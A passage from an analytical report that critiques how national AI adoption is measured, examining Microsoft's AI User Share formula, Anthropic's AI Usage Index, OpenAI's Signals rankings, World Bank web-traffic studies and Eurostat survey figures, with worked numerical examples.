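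The constant of 0.1 in the device factor acts as a floor. It hardly affects countries with plenty of computers, but it greatly raises those with very few. With the lowest ratio and 90th percentile from the example:

| Devices per 100 people | Treated as | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 400% |
| 5 | 12.7 | 154% |
| 10 | 17.2 | 72% |
| 30 | 35.2 | 17% |
| 60 | 62.2 | 4% |

The country with the fewest devices always gets 0.1, whether it has 1 device per 100 people or 8. Misra and colleagues added this floor because they thought the estimates for such countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. Their concern has some basis, since several people often share a computer at a school or an internet café. But nothing in the paper supports 0.1 over 0.05, and using 0.05 would nearly halve the estimates for the poorest countries.

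Blending mostly affects Europe, where Misra and colleagues say that the vast majority of users in some countries refuse to send data. It moves estimates for both heavy-using and light-using countries towards the world average. It also dampens changes over time. If a country's sharing rate is a fifth of the world average, its estimate reflects only a fifth of any real rise among its Microsoft users, and the rest of the estimate's movement comes from changes in the world average.

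The figures for Denmark, Germany and Poland may show the effect of heavy blending. Their shares in the first half of 2025 were 26.6%, 26.5% and 26.4%. All three rose by 2.1 points in the second half and by another 2.5 points in the first quarter of 2026. Poland's income per head is about a third of Denmark's, so it would be surprising if AI were spreading at exactly the same rate in both. The match could also be a coincidence, and outsiders can't tell which it was because the paper's country table doesn't include sharing rates.

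### How much of the link with income is built in

Misra and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and GDP per head. They interpret this as evidence that AI use is closely linked to a country's economic strength.

Some of that correlation comes from the formula. If 25% of Microsoft users in every country used AI, a country with 5 devices per 100 people would get a desktop share of 3.2%, and one at the cap would get 25%. Richer countries have more computers per person, so AI User Share would rise with income even if computer owners everywhere used AI at the same rate. The mobile multiplier offsets part of this effect, because phones account for more of the traffic where PCs are scarce.

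A measure of adoption should include the device factor, because people without a device can't use a chatbot. However, the 0.83 correlation isn't independent evidence that income affects AI use beyond its effect on who owns a computer. The correlation between income and the first term alone, the share of Microsoft users who use AI, would be much more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

The formula may also help to explain why AI User Share levels off among rich countries. The 90th-percentile cap stops the device factor from rising any further in the best-equipped countries, and blending pushes some European ones towards the middle. Misra and colleagues observed that most rich countries fell between 25% and 45%, and suggested a possible ceiling under current conditions, but by the first quarter of 2026, Norway, Ireland and France were all above 47%.

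### Burundi's 55%

Of the 147 economies, 36 have no estimate of their own because they have too little device data or fewer than 2 million people. Misra and colleagues group them into small regions and give every member the regional figure. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, gets the same figure, 8.71%, as 11 other West African countries. Turkmenistan and Afghanistan both get 5.15%, although income per head is about $8,200 in Turkmenistan and $400 in Afghanistan.

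The East African group (Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda) has a figure of 6.37%. Rwanda has its own estimate of 6.05%. It therefore ranks below neighbouring Burundi, which has a fifth of Rwanda's income and takes the group's figure because it has no measurement of its own.

The results get stranger when Misra and colleagues divide AI User Share by the proportion of people who are online. Only about 11.6% of Burundians are online, so 6.37% of the population becomes 55% of the connected population. Tanzania has the same 6.37% share but a larger proportion of people online, so it gets 23%. Uganda gets 66%, the highest figure in the table, ahead of Singapore (61%) and the United Arab Emirates (59%). These figures are not credible, because each divides a usage share for a region of eight countries by the proportion of people online in just one of them.

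The paper marks these countries with a dagger, but the dagger is easily lost when somebody copies the table. The same team has since used a better method for American counties. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates AI use in each county with a Bayesian model that also uses data from neighbouring counties. In models of this kind, the estimate for a place with little data depends heavily on its neighbours but still reflects the place's own data. A version for countries would probably not give Uganda and Tanzania identical shares.

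### Access or demand?

The paper's main policy conclusion is that poor countries lack access to AI, not demand for it. This conclusion comes from comparing the 15 countries with the lowest internet use to the others. All of these countries have their own estimates, so the comparison doesn't use the regional averages.

| | 15 least connected countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI User Share | 9% | 17% |
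| AI User Share among people online | 23% | 20% |

In Zambia the share rises from 12% of the population to 34% of those online, and in Pakistan from 10% to 33%. Misra and colleagues conclude that access is the main obstacle, because the 15 countries trail overall but lead among people online.

The floor could account for all of that lead. The lead disappears if the floor inflates the estimates for the 15 countries by 15% more than it inflates those for the others. Suppose the least connected countries typically have 10 devices per 100 people and the others have 60. Removing the overstatements calculated above would cut the share of people online who use AI from 23% to about 13% in the first group, and from 20% to about 19% in the second. People online in poor countries would then be using AI less than people online elsewhere.

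Even so, internet access would explain much of the gap in AI use. On the same assumptions, the shares of the whole population using AI would be about 5% and 16%, a ratio of three to one, compared with less than one and a half to one among people online. So being offline probably does keep many people in poor countries from using AI. The stronger claim, that demand among those already online matches or exceeds the rest of the world's, depends on device counts that the paper doesn't give.

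Even perfect device counts would leave two other problems. Where only a third of people are online, they tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the rest, so their use of AI is a poor guide to what everyone else would do with a connection. Misra and colleagues accept this, and recommend digital literacy programmes as well as infrastructure. The data also can't show how many people are held back by price or language among the roughly three quarters of those online in these countries who do not use AI.

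### Why China has two figures

Misra and colleagues report two figures for China, 15.4% and 20%. The first, from the country table, is an average of data going back to late 2024, used to smooth out seasonal effects. The second is the latest value of a three-month rolling average, which stood at about 8% before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025. The longer average is lower because it still includes those early months. The paper's estimate of 195 million Chinese users matches the 20% figure, whereas 15.4% would give about 150 million.

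Long averages are a reasonable way to compare countries at a point in time, but they are less suitable as a baseline for growth. The figures that Microsoft later labelled "H1 2025" are the same averages, which include data from late 2024. Microsoft's reported 43% growth in South Korea's share since June 2025 is measured from one of these averages, so the growth since June itself was probably smaller.

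Some of the rise in China from 8% to 20%, which Misra and colleagues present as proof that telemetry can pick up changes within weeks, may be people moving from a service that Microsoft doesn't track to one that it does. The 19 tracked services do not include Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, so someone who had used Doubao for a year and tried DeepSeek in February 2025 would have counted as a new AI user.

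### The series up to mid-2026

Microsoft continued the series with *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reported that the second-quarter update came out on 21 September 2026 and again covers 147 economies.

| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
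| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
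| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

News reports give different figures for the Emirates' AI adoption rate in the second quarter of 2026. The Chinese report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives 70.1%. The Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) and the Emirati newspaper الاتحاد, in *مايكروسوفت* (2026), give 73.3%. The lower number is Microsoft's own figure for the first quarter, so the Chinese report probably repeated it by mistake. The higher figure also fits Jassem's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026), which describes the Emirates as pulling further ahead of Singapore. Their lead was 6.7 points in the first quarter, and in the second it would be 9.0 points with the higher figure but 5.8 with the lower one.

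The gap between North and South, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide, has grown in percentage points in every update, but the ratio between the two has barely changed. From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the North's share grew by 26% and the South's by 24%. When Microsoft says that adoption in the North grew "more than twice as fast" in the first quarter, it is comparing a gain of 2.8 percentage points with one of 1.3. Relative to their starting levels, the gains were 11% and 9%.

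Both descriptions are correct. The gap in points shows how many more people in every hundred have taken up AI in the North than in the South. The ratio is better for judging whether the South's growth rate is lagging, and so far it hardly is. With most technologies, the gap in points grows at first even if poorer countries follow the same path a few years later, because adoption speeds up in richer countries first.

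An error in Microsoft's estimate for China could change the measured gap between North and South more than any trend in the table. The published averages imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people. China alone has almost that many, so Microsoft must count it in the South, where it makes up nearly a quarter of the working-age population. According to AIport, an AI newsletter, official Chinese statistics put generative AI use at about 36.5% of the population in 2025, compared with Microsoft's estimate of 16.3%. If the official figure were right, the South's share in late 2025 would have been about 19% instead of 14.1%, and the gap with the North about 6 points instead of 10.6. This is a rough bound, because the two figures may be based on different definitions of use.

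It is hard to tell whether growth is slowing. The world share rose by 1.5 points between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and by 1.0 point in the following quarter. If the figures are averages over each period, the first rise took about four and a half months and the second took three, so the monthly pace was the same. If they describe the end of each period, growth slowed by a third. Some phrases in Microsoft's reports suggest averages, and others suggest end-of-period figures.

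*Global AI Adoption in 2025* describes its 16.3% figure as "roughly one in six people worldwide". That figure is a share of people aged 15 to 64, who are about two thirds of the world's population. If nobody outside that age range used AI, the share of the world's population using it would be closer to one in nine.

Microsoft's evidence that these changes happened is stronger than its explanations for them. It attributes South Korea's jump in the second half of 2025 to government policy, better Korean in the leading models, and a craze for cartoon images made with ChatGPT. But the craze was in April, and some of the policies came only towards the end of the year. The evidence for the language explanation is stronger. On South Korea's university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. Japan's share also rose quickly as models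 improved in Japanese. However, Microsoft's reports don't check whether use grew less in countries where models had not improved in the local language, which would be a proper test.

### Validation and outside criticism

Misra and colleagues offer three checks on their measure. The first is that its top five countries all appear in the top 20 of several other AI reports and indices. One of these, the Oxford Insights readiness index, measures something else, and rich, highly digitised countries do well on nearly every such list.

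Misra and colleagues also compare their ranking with the World Bank's, which is based on ChatGPT traffic per internet user. The two rankings broadly agree on Singapore, the United States and Canada but not on very small countries such as Suriname, which is near the top of the World Bank's list. Misra and colleagues suspect that a few heavy users distort the traffic figures in such countries. They may be right, but their figure for Suriname is a regional average, so it can't be used to test this explanation.

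The third check uses Google searches for "ChatGPT". Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama rank exceptionally high, and the paper cites this as confirmation that people in many developing countries are keen on AI. But Sri Lanka's AI User Share is only 6.2%, or 12% of people online, one of the lowest figures in South Asia. Peru, at 16% of people online, is also below average. The search data therefore contradict the measure for at least one of the five countries chosen to support it. The paper's reference links to a single day of searches for "chatgp", without the final t, which may be a copying error but makes the check harder to trust.

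None of the three compares AI User Share with a good survey of the same population in the same months, which would be the most direct test.

Misra and colleagues warn that the data over-represent desktop computers and the kind of people who use Microsoft products, and that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and partly in China. They suggest adding data from companies that track mobile apps and web traffic. Microsoft's later reports describe the measure as adjusted for "internet penetration". The paper's formulas contain no such term, so either the reports' wording is loose or the method has changed.

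AIport's critique is the most detailed from outside. Its strongest point is that people often use AI inside other products. Tencent's Yuanbao works within the messaging app WeChat, and Yandex and Baidu have built assistants into browsers, maps and shopping. People can use these without visiting any of the 19 tracked services. Microsoft's estimate that DeepSeek has 89% of the Chinese market illustrates the problem, since AIport reports that Doubao, which is not tracked, has over 100 million users a day. In Russia, the parliamentarian Anton Gorelkin objected that Microsoft had left the country and could see very little of it. AIport also notes that people who reach foreign chatbots through a virtual private network (VPN) appear to be in another country. This lowers the figures for China, Iran and Russia, and might raise them wherever the VPN's servers are.

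Two of AIport's objections to Microsoft's estimates are mistaken. The 90-minute filter applies to time spent on the Microsoft product, not on AI services as AIport assumes, so it pushes the estimates up and does not leave out casual AI users. Blending undercounts adoption only in countries above the world average, while AIport claims it does so in general.

Microsoft could answer many of these questions by publishing each country's data-sharing rate, device count and mobile ratio, so that others could recompute the shares with a different floor or a more realistic overlap. Without such an analysis, the estimates have no error margins, and small differences look meaningful. In late 2025 the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were both at 38.9%, and Microsoft reported that the Netherlands had moved ahead. In the next update the United Kingdom was ahead again by 0.1 percentage points.

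## Chatbot records and web traffic

AI companies have better data on their own chatbots than Microsoft does, because every conversation passes through their servers with an internet address that usually identifies the country. Anthropic and OpenAI publish country figures based on these records. Web-traffic firms cover many companies' chatbots but have to estimate the visits. Nearly all of these sources count conversations, messages or visits instead of people, so they combine adoption (how many people use chatbots) with intensity (how much each person uses them).

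### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced the AI Usage Index (AUI):

AUI = country's share of Claude conversations / country's share of working-age population

India had 7.2% of the conversations and an AUI of 0.27, so its share of the baseline population must have been 7.2 / 0.27, or about 27%. But India has less than a fifth of the world's people aged 15 to 64. The same calculation for the United States, which had 21.6% of the conversations and an AUI of 3.62, gives 6%, while its true share is about 4%. The baseline therefore seems to leave out China and other countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. If it covered the whole world, every AUI would be nearly 50% higher, and India's would be about 0.4, but the order of countries would stay the same.

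The data are a random sample of a million conversations on Claude's Free and Pro plans from 4 to 11 August 2025. Anthropic dropped traffic that it recognised as coming from VPNs or hosting services.

| Country | Share of conversations | AUI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1.1% | 7.00 |
| Singapore | 0.6% | 4.57 |
| Australia | 1.9% | 4.10 |
| South Korea | 3.7% | 3.73 |
| United States | 21.6% | 3.62 |
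| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 2.67 |
| Germany | 2.6% | 1.84 |
| Indonesia | 1.9% | 0.36 |
| India | 7.2% | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.7% | 0.20 |

Appel and colleagues rank only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, but the figures for some of these countries are still imprecise. Malta ranked ninth with an AUI of 2.83, based on 283 conversations. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 2.5 to 3.2, which could put Malta anywhere from 7th to 13th. The true range is wider because one heavy user can account for many of the conversations.

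A single week may also be unrepresentative. In early August, schools are on holiday in much of Europe and North America but not in India, and coursework made up 19% of Claude use when Anthropic measured it in November.

### How an AUI can fall while use grows

In January, Anthropic (2026) published a second set of country figures, which covered a week in November 2025 and added its more expensive Max plan. The gaps between countries had hardly changed. Denmark's AUI was 2.1, down from 2.31 in August.

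Danes were probably using Claude more, not less. A country's AUI changes by the factor

(1 + growth of use in the country) / (1 + growth of use in all countries)

as long as population shares stay the same. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper from the IMF, cite estimates that visits to Claude's website rose from 149 million in August to 176 million in November, or by 18%. If conversations grew at the same rate, Danish use went up by about 7%. Denmark's AUI fell because use elsewhere grew faster.

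For the same reason, the AUI can't show whether AI use is spreading worldwide. Its population-weighted average is always 1. If every country doubled its use of Claude, no country's AUI would change.

By mid-2026 Australia had overtaken Israel in Claude use per person. Tarre (2026), in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*, reported that Australians used Claude more than six times as much as their population would predict, up from 4.1 times a year earlier. Some of that rise may come from a change in method. Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling for its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), and it now counts sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work, along with ordinary chats. Continuous sampling should make later comparisons more reliable, but it makes comparisons with 2025 less reliable.

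### Income and the argument over it

Claude use rises with income. Across countries with at least 200 conversations, Appel and colleagues found that 1% more GDP per working-age person goes with 0.69% more use per head, and that income accounts for 71% of the variation in use (with use and income both in logarithms). A country with twice another's income would typically use Claude about 1.6 times as much per head, and one with ten times the income about five times as much. Anthropic found almost the same slope, 0.7, in the November data.

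The 200-conversation minimum probably makes the slope look flatter than it is. A country with 5 million working-age people needs an AUI of about 0.15 to reach the minimum, so a small, poor country stays in the analysis only if it uses Claude fairly heavily.

*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, a January 2026 article on the science-blog archive Rogue Scholar, disputes Anthropic's claim that GDP per head explains uneven adoption well. When the article splits the countries into three equal groups by income and fits a separate line to each, the relationship weakens in all three. Among the 37 middle-income countries left after dropping the Seychelles, the slope is 0.44 and income accounts for about 17% of the variation. The article concludes that education, infrastructure, language or the popularity of ChatGPT may matter more than income in these countries.

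The 17% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because narrowing the range of incomes lowers the fit even if the relationship is the same everywhere. The share of variation that income accounts for is

R² = b²V / (b²V + E)

where b is the slope, V the variance of log income and E the variance due to everything else. An R² of 0.71 means that b²V is 2.4 times E. The middle third of countries has only about a ninth of the full variance of log income if incomes are evenly spread on the log scale, and about a sixteenth if they follow a bell curve. Keeping b and E the same, R² in the middle group should then fall to 21% or 13%. The article's 17% is in between, so it is about what one would expect if Anthropic's single line were right for every country.

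The lower slope would be better evidence, since a narrow range of incomes doesn't flatten a slope by itself, though it does make the slope imprecise. With 37 countries and an R² of 17%, the standard error is about 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, which includes Anthropic's 0.7. The article found nearly the same slope in the August data, but that data covers mostly the same countries three months earlier, so it adds little evidence.

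In August the Seychelles were in the "lower middle" tier, with an AUI between 0.37 and 0.85, but in the November data their AUI was many times that of any comparable country. One week of unusual traffic was enough to move such a small country to the top of the world ranking. The article plausibly attributes the jump to VPN traffic and says that Anthropic should have removed the Seychelles. A note in Anthropic's report says that it did exclude them from its geographic analyses, because much of the traffic was abusive, but the public dataset evidently still included them.

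The article's points about what the data can support are sounder. The Financial Times had reported the January release under a headline about rich countries' use of AI deepening inequality, but Anthropic had not estimated any effect of adoption on national productivity or growth. GDP per head is also a proxy for many other things, as Anthropic acknowledges. The article's own growth figures don't show a simple divergence by income. Between August and November, median growth was 26% in high-income countries, 14% in middle-income countries and 22% in low-income ones.

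### What an IMF paper does with five waves

Fan and Nguyen use five releases of Anthropic's data, from January 2025 to February 2026, each based on about a million conversations. Only the last three have figures by country. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a work task, and Fan and Nguyen use these matches to build two measures.

The labour cost equivalent estimates the monetary value of the time that AI saves. It multiplies the estimated number of conversations on each task by the hours saved per conversation and the local wage for the occupation. Claude itself estimates the hours, for example 3.24 for a conversation about modifying software. The total for 86 countries is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their GDP, and high-income countries account for 96% of that total.

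That total depends heavily on a guess about Claude's market share. Fan and Nguyen estimate that people have 200 million conversations a week with Claude, and divide by an assumed share of 25% to get 800 million for all chatbots. They also report that Claude has only 3% to 4% of chatbot web traffic, and using that share instead would give a total of $17 trillion to $22 trillion. They chose 25% because they regard the sample as mostly professional use, but Anthropic classed only 46% of the November conversations as work. They got their published range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion by varying both the share, between 15% and 35%, and the number of conversations.

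Applying the same market share to every country is the more serious problem when comparing countries. If Indians mostly use ChatGPT, the method underestimates the time that AI saves in India.

Their second measure, the AI concentration index, asks whether the savings go to well-paid occupations:

ACI = (2/μ) Σ g_s (R_s − ½) e_s

Here g_s is an occupation's share of the hours saved, e_s is its share of employment, R_s is its position on the country's wage ladder from 0 to 1, and μ is the sum of g_s × e_s. An index of 0 means the time savings don't favour either end of the ladder, and an index of 1 means they all go to the very top. The index is 0.49 for the United States, 0.78 for Kenya, 0.84 for India and 0.98 for Tanzania. The formula multiplies by employment an extra time, since g_s already counts the hours saved across the whole occupation. The standard concentration index for the United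 States would be 0.44, so the error there is small.

The high values for poor countries are less certain. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds any task with fewer than 15 conversations in a country. A country with 200 conversations can therefore have at most 13 published tasks out of more than 3,000. These will be its most popular tasks, which are often about software. Of the 81 countries present in all three waves, 20 had all their published conversations in a single occupational group. For those countries, the index depends only on where that group ranks by wage. Fan and Nguyen conclude that AI's gains in poor countries go almost entirely to a small professional elite. They may be right, but the privacy rule would push the index towards that result even if they were wrong.

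They also come closer than other researchers to testing whether readiness predicts AI use among countries with similar incomes. In their regressions, the regulation score from the IMF's AI Preparedness Index predicts the value of time saved relative to GDP, and income no longer predicts it once they include that score and other country characteristics. But they left out the index's other three dimensions because these track income too closely. They also don't control for earlier AI use, and their estimate of the value of time saved is based on Claude alone.

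Concentration fell faster in countries where English is an official language, which Fan and Nguyen attribute to the amount of English in the models' training data. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, at about 0.004 per quarter. At that rate, it would take 18 years to add up to a gap as large as the one between Kenya and the United States.

### OpenAI Signals and the trouble with ranks

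ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, so OpenAI's records should be a better source on ordinary people. OpenAI (2026) launched a data series called Signals in February. It covers messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans, but excludes users who say they are under 18 or who have opted out of letting their data be used for training. OpenAI publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups and adds random noise to them so that nobody can identify individuals.

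OpenAI ranks countries by messages per head but doesn't publish the underlying figures. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) shows Japan rising from 43rd to 35th between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, Haiti from 91st to 82nd, and Austria from 15th to 11th. Nobody outside the company can tell from these ranks whether Haitians send half as many messages per head as Austrians or a hundredth as many.

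With OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, the company announced that "the adoption gap is closing". Its public evidence was a map of rank changes for 144 countries, on which Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica had climbed the most. But a country can climb the ranking while falling further behind the leader:

| | Messages per head, first quarter | Rank | Messages per head, second quarter | Rank |
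|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torvia | 100 | 1 | 140 | 1 |
| Velmar | 50 | 2 | 52 | 4 |
| Pelland | 49 | 3 | 54 | 3 |
| Ostrin | 48 | 4 | 56 | 2 |

Ostrin rises two places in the ranking, but its gap with Torvia widens from 52 messages per head to 84. Torvia's figure also increases from 2.1 times Ostrin's to 2.5 times.

Large moves are easiest in the middle of a ranking, where many countries have similar figures. Random fluctuations can also make countries appear to be catching up, because those in first and last place can move only towards the middle. OpenAI said in a note in May that the changes "reflect relative movement, not total usage". The company may well have unpublished figures showing that the gap is closing, since it also says that use grew faster in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa than elsewhere. It could show whether the gap is closing by publishing messages per head as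 a ratio to the world average, as Anthropic does with conversations.

### Reasoning per subscriber

A third measure is how deeply people use AI. Reasoning models generate text to work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI counts this text in reasoning tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) calls the number of reasoning tokens per user "thinking capabilities". The "overhang" is the gap between what AI can do and what people typically use it for.

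Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, the leading countries use three times as much reasoning per user as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam rank highest, and OpenAI has since placed India in the top five.

It is hard to square this with India's AUI of 0.27 until one looks at the denominators. The AUI divides by everyone of working age. OpenAI divides by active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, although its summary describes the result as use "per person". An invented example shows how much this can matter:

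| | Velmar | Torvia |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 64 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Plus subscribers | 50,000 | 800,000 |
| Reasoning tokens per subscriber per month | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Reasoning tokens per person aged 15 to 64 | 1,500 | 8,000 |

Velmar leads Torvia by three to one per subscriber but trails it by more than five to one per person. Price makes this pattern likely in practice. Twenty dollars a month is nearly a tenth of average income in India at market exchange rates and about 0.3% in the United States, so Indians who pay it probably use the service heavily. A price rise could move a poor country up the per-subscriber ranking by driving away its lighter users.

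OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its methods note and explains that it chose Plus users because they all have the same access to reasoning models. That makes sense for comparing how subscribers use the service, but the measure is much less suitable for judging which countries are making the most of AI. Use is also very uneven within India, where the ten leading cities have about half of the users and less than a tenth of the people.

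### The World Bank's traffic studies

Researchers can also measure chatbot use without the companies' own records. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a 2024 paper by World Bank economists Liu and Wang, used website traffic to compare countries. It found that the 40 leading AI tools had nearly 3 billion visits a month by March 2024, 82.5% of them to ChatGPT.

Liu, Huang and Wang's (2025) update in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* covers 60 tools up to mid-2025. The data come from Semrush, which tracks the browsing of large panels of internet users and scales up the results with its own statistical models. Semrush assigns visits to countries by IP address. By April 2025, ChatGPT's share of visits to these tools had fallen to 77%.

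Liu and colleagues split ChatGPT traffic into adoption and intensity:

visits per internet user = (ChatGPT users / internet users) × (visits / ChatGPT users)

Over the year to April 2025, the number of ChatGPT users worldwide grew by 42% and visits per user by 50%. Together, these increases account for the 113% rise in total visits (1.42 × 1.50 = 2.13).

Adoption was higher in richer countries. ChatGPT reached 24% of internet users in high-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. People who used it were about equally active everywhere. The published totals imply that users in high-income countries made about five visits each in April 2024, that users elsewhere made nearly six, and that both groups made about eight a month a year later.

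The number of users grew at similar rates in high-income (43%), upper-middle-income (42%) and lower-middle-income countries (37%), although Liu and colleagues conclude that high-income countries are "pulling decisively ahead". High-income countries increased their share of traffic mainly because their users, who had been making fewer visits each, caught up.

The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), published a month later, gives a more optimistic account of similar figures. It describes middle-income countries as rapidly becoming active users, with more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. But these countries have about three quarters of the world's people, and according to Liu and colleagues, their share of traffic had fallen from 45% to 43% in a year.

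The traffic data also conflict with Microsoft's finding that internet users in the least connected countries use AI at least as much as those elsewhere. Liu and colleagues count only ChatGPT, and Semrush may miss many people who use it through a phone app, which would lower the figures most in poor countries. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of 24% to 0.7%. Microsoft's method also inflates its estimates for countries with few computers, so actual use is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

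### Why small countries come top

Singapore, Luxembourg and Lithuania lead the World Bank's ranking, each with more than four ChatGPT visits per internet user per month. Israel and Singapore led the AUI in August 2025. These rankings partly reflect real differences in use, as most of these countries are rich and well connected and have many office workers. But small places also have an advantage in any ranking per head, because large countries average their busiest cities with everywhere else. Claude use per head in Washington, D.C., was 3.82 times the American average, which was 3.62 times the baseline. As a separate country, the city would have had an AUI of nearly 14, twice Israel's.

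VPNs can also inflate a small country's figure, because visits are counted where the VPN server is, not where the user is. Luxembourg has roughly 650,000 internet users. Suppose they make four visits each a month, and that a million people in China, about one in a thousand of those online, reach ChatGPT through VPN servers in Luxembourg and make eight visits each. Luxembourg's figure would rise from 4 visits per internet user to about 16. The same 8 million visits would add less than 1% to the American total. Liu and colleagues accept that VPNs distort the figures for small and offshore economies more than those for large ones, but they publish no corrected ranking.

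Liu and Wang checked the Semrush estimates against Google searches, app downloads and data from a rival traffic company, SimilarWeb, and found similar trends. These checks support the estimates of growth over time more than the estimated level of traffic in a country as small as Luxembourg, especially since a VPN can make both Google searches and ChatGPT visits appear to come from the wrong country. Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because the data are proprietary and the World Bank cannot release them.

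### What the records leave out

A company's records measure a country's AI use multiplied by the company's share of the market there. If people in Velmar use AI as much as the world average, but Claude has half its usual market share there, Velmar's AUI is 0.5. Market shares vary a lot between countries. Liu and colleagues found that the French chatbot Le Chat gets 69% of its traffic from Europe and several Chinese tools get over 90% of theirs from China. Claude received less than 2% of visits to the 60 tools in their data in April 2025, so a modest difference in local taste could greatly change a country's AUI. OpenAI's data have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A country whose people switch from ChatGPT to Gemini would drop in the Signals ranking even if they used AI more.

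Neither company's data includes countries it doesn't serve, such as China in Anthropic's case. Semrush covers Chinese services, but poorly. It recorded only 33 million visits to Doubao in all of April 2025, compared with AIport's later figure of more than 100 million users a day. Doubao grew between those dates, but app use probably explains most of the gap.

Anthropic's removal of VPN traffic is sensible, but it also removes genuine users who have a VPN switched on. A larger problem is that 194,613 of the million conversations in the February 2026 sample are missing from the country figures. Fan and Nguyen attribute 181,586 of these to countries with fewer than 200 conversations each, which can't be right because it would take more than 900 such countries. If the missing conversations come disproportionately from a few places, the AUIs of those places are too low.

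These sources also miss most business use. Companies often build AI into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic has published country figures for people's conversations with Claude but not for its API, where 74% of the traffic was work-related in November 2025. Signals also leaves out ChatGPT's business and education products. Estonia has put the education version into every secondary school, and more than 60% of teachers use it weekly, but none of that use counts towards Estonia's rank. If those teachers had switched from personal accounts to school ones, the programme would have lowered the country's rank.

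The unit of counting is also becoming a problem as people hand longer jobs to AI agents. Anthropic found that a blog post or article typically takes 13 exchanges to produce in a chat, but only a single prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent. A measure based on messages would count 13 times as much use in the chat for the same kind of output.

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an open model, such as those from DeepSeek, and run it without contacting the developer again. Visits to DeepSeek's website reflect only use of the company's own chatbot. A hospital that runs such a model on its own machines to keep patient records private doesn't appear in any of these sources, and Liu and colleagues say they have no data to estimate how common this is.

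## Surveys of people and firms, and how they compare with usage data

Surveys can capture AI use that doesn't appear in any AI company's records, such as a nurse's use of a model that runs on her hospital's own computers. Interviewers can also ask people who don't use AI why they don't. But surveys have their own errors, and in parts of Europe their results differ greatly from Microsoft's estimates.

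### What a probability survey can measure

In a probability survey, everyone in a defined population has a known chance of selection that is greater than zero. If person i's chance was π_i, the statistician gives that person's answer a weight of w_i = 1/π_i. The estimated share of users is

share = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

where y_i is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user. Suppose that 2 million of Velmar's 10 million working-age people live in the capital, where 70% used AI last month, and that only 1.25% of the other 8 million did. Interviewers talk to 800 people in each area and find 560 users in the capital and 10 elsewhere. The raw share is 570/1,600, or 36%. But each person interviewed in the capital represents 2,500 people and each of the others represents 10,000. The weighted share is (560 × 2,500 + 10 × 10,000) / 10 million, which gives the true figure of 15%.

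Random selection also lets the statistician calculate a margin of error. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin around a share p is

±1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

For a share of 33%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 0.8 points with 12,000. The margin doesn't include errors caused by people who refuse to take part or answer wrongly, and a larger sample doesn't reduce those errors.

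### Eurostat's household survey

The best comparable figures on individuals come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. According to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), national statistical institutes surveyed about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU in 2025, an average of about 12,000 per country. The surveys, conducted in person, by phone or online, asked whether people had used generative AI tools in the last three months to create content such as text, images, code or videos, and named ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and others as examples. Eurostat had not asked about generative AI before, so the data can't yet show growth.

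Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of individuals had used AI tools. The share was the same among people aged 25 to 64, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

| Group | Used generative AI in the last three months |
|---|---|
| Men | 35% |
| Women | 30% |
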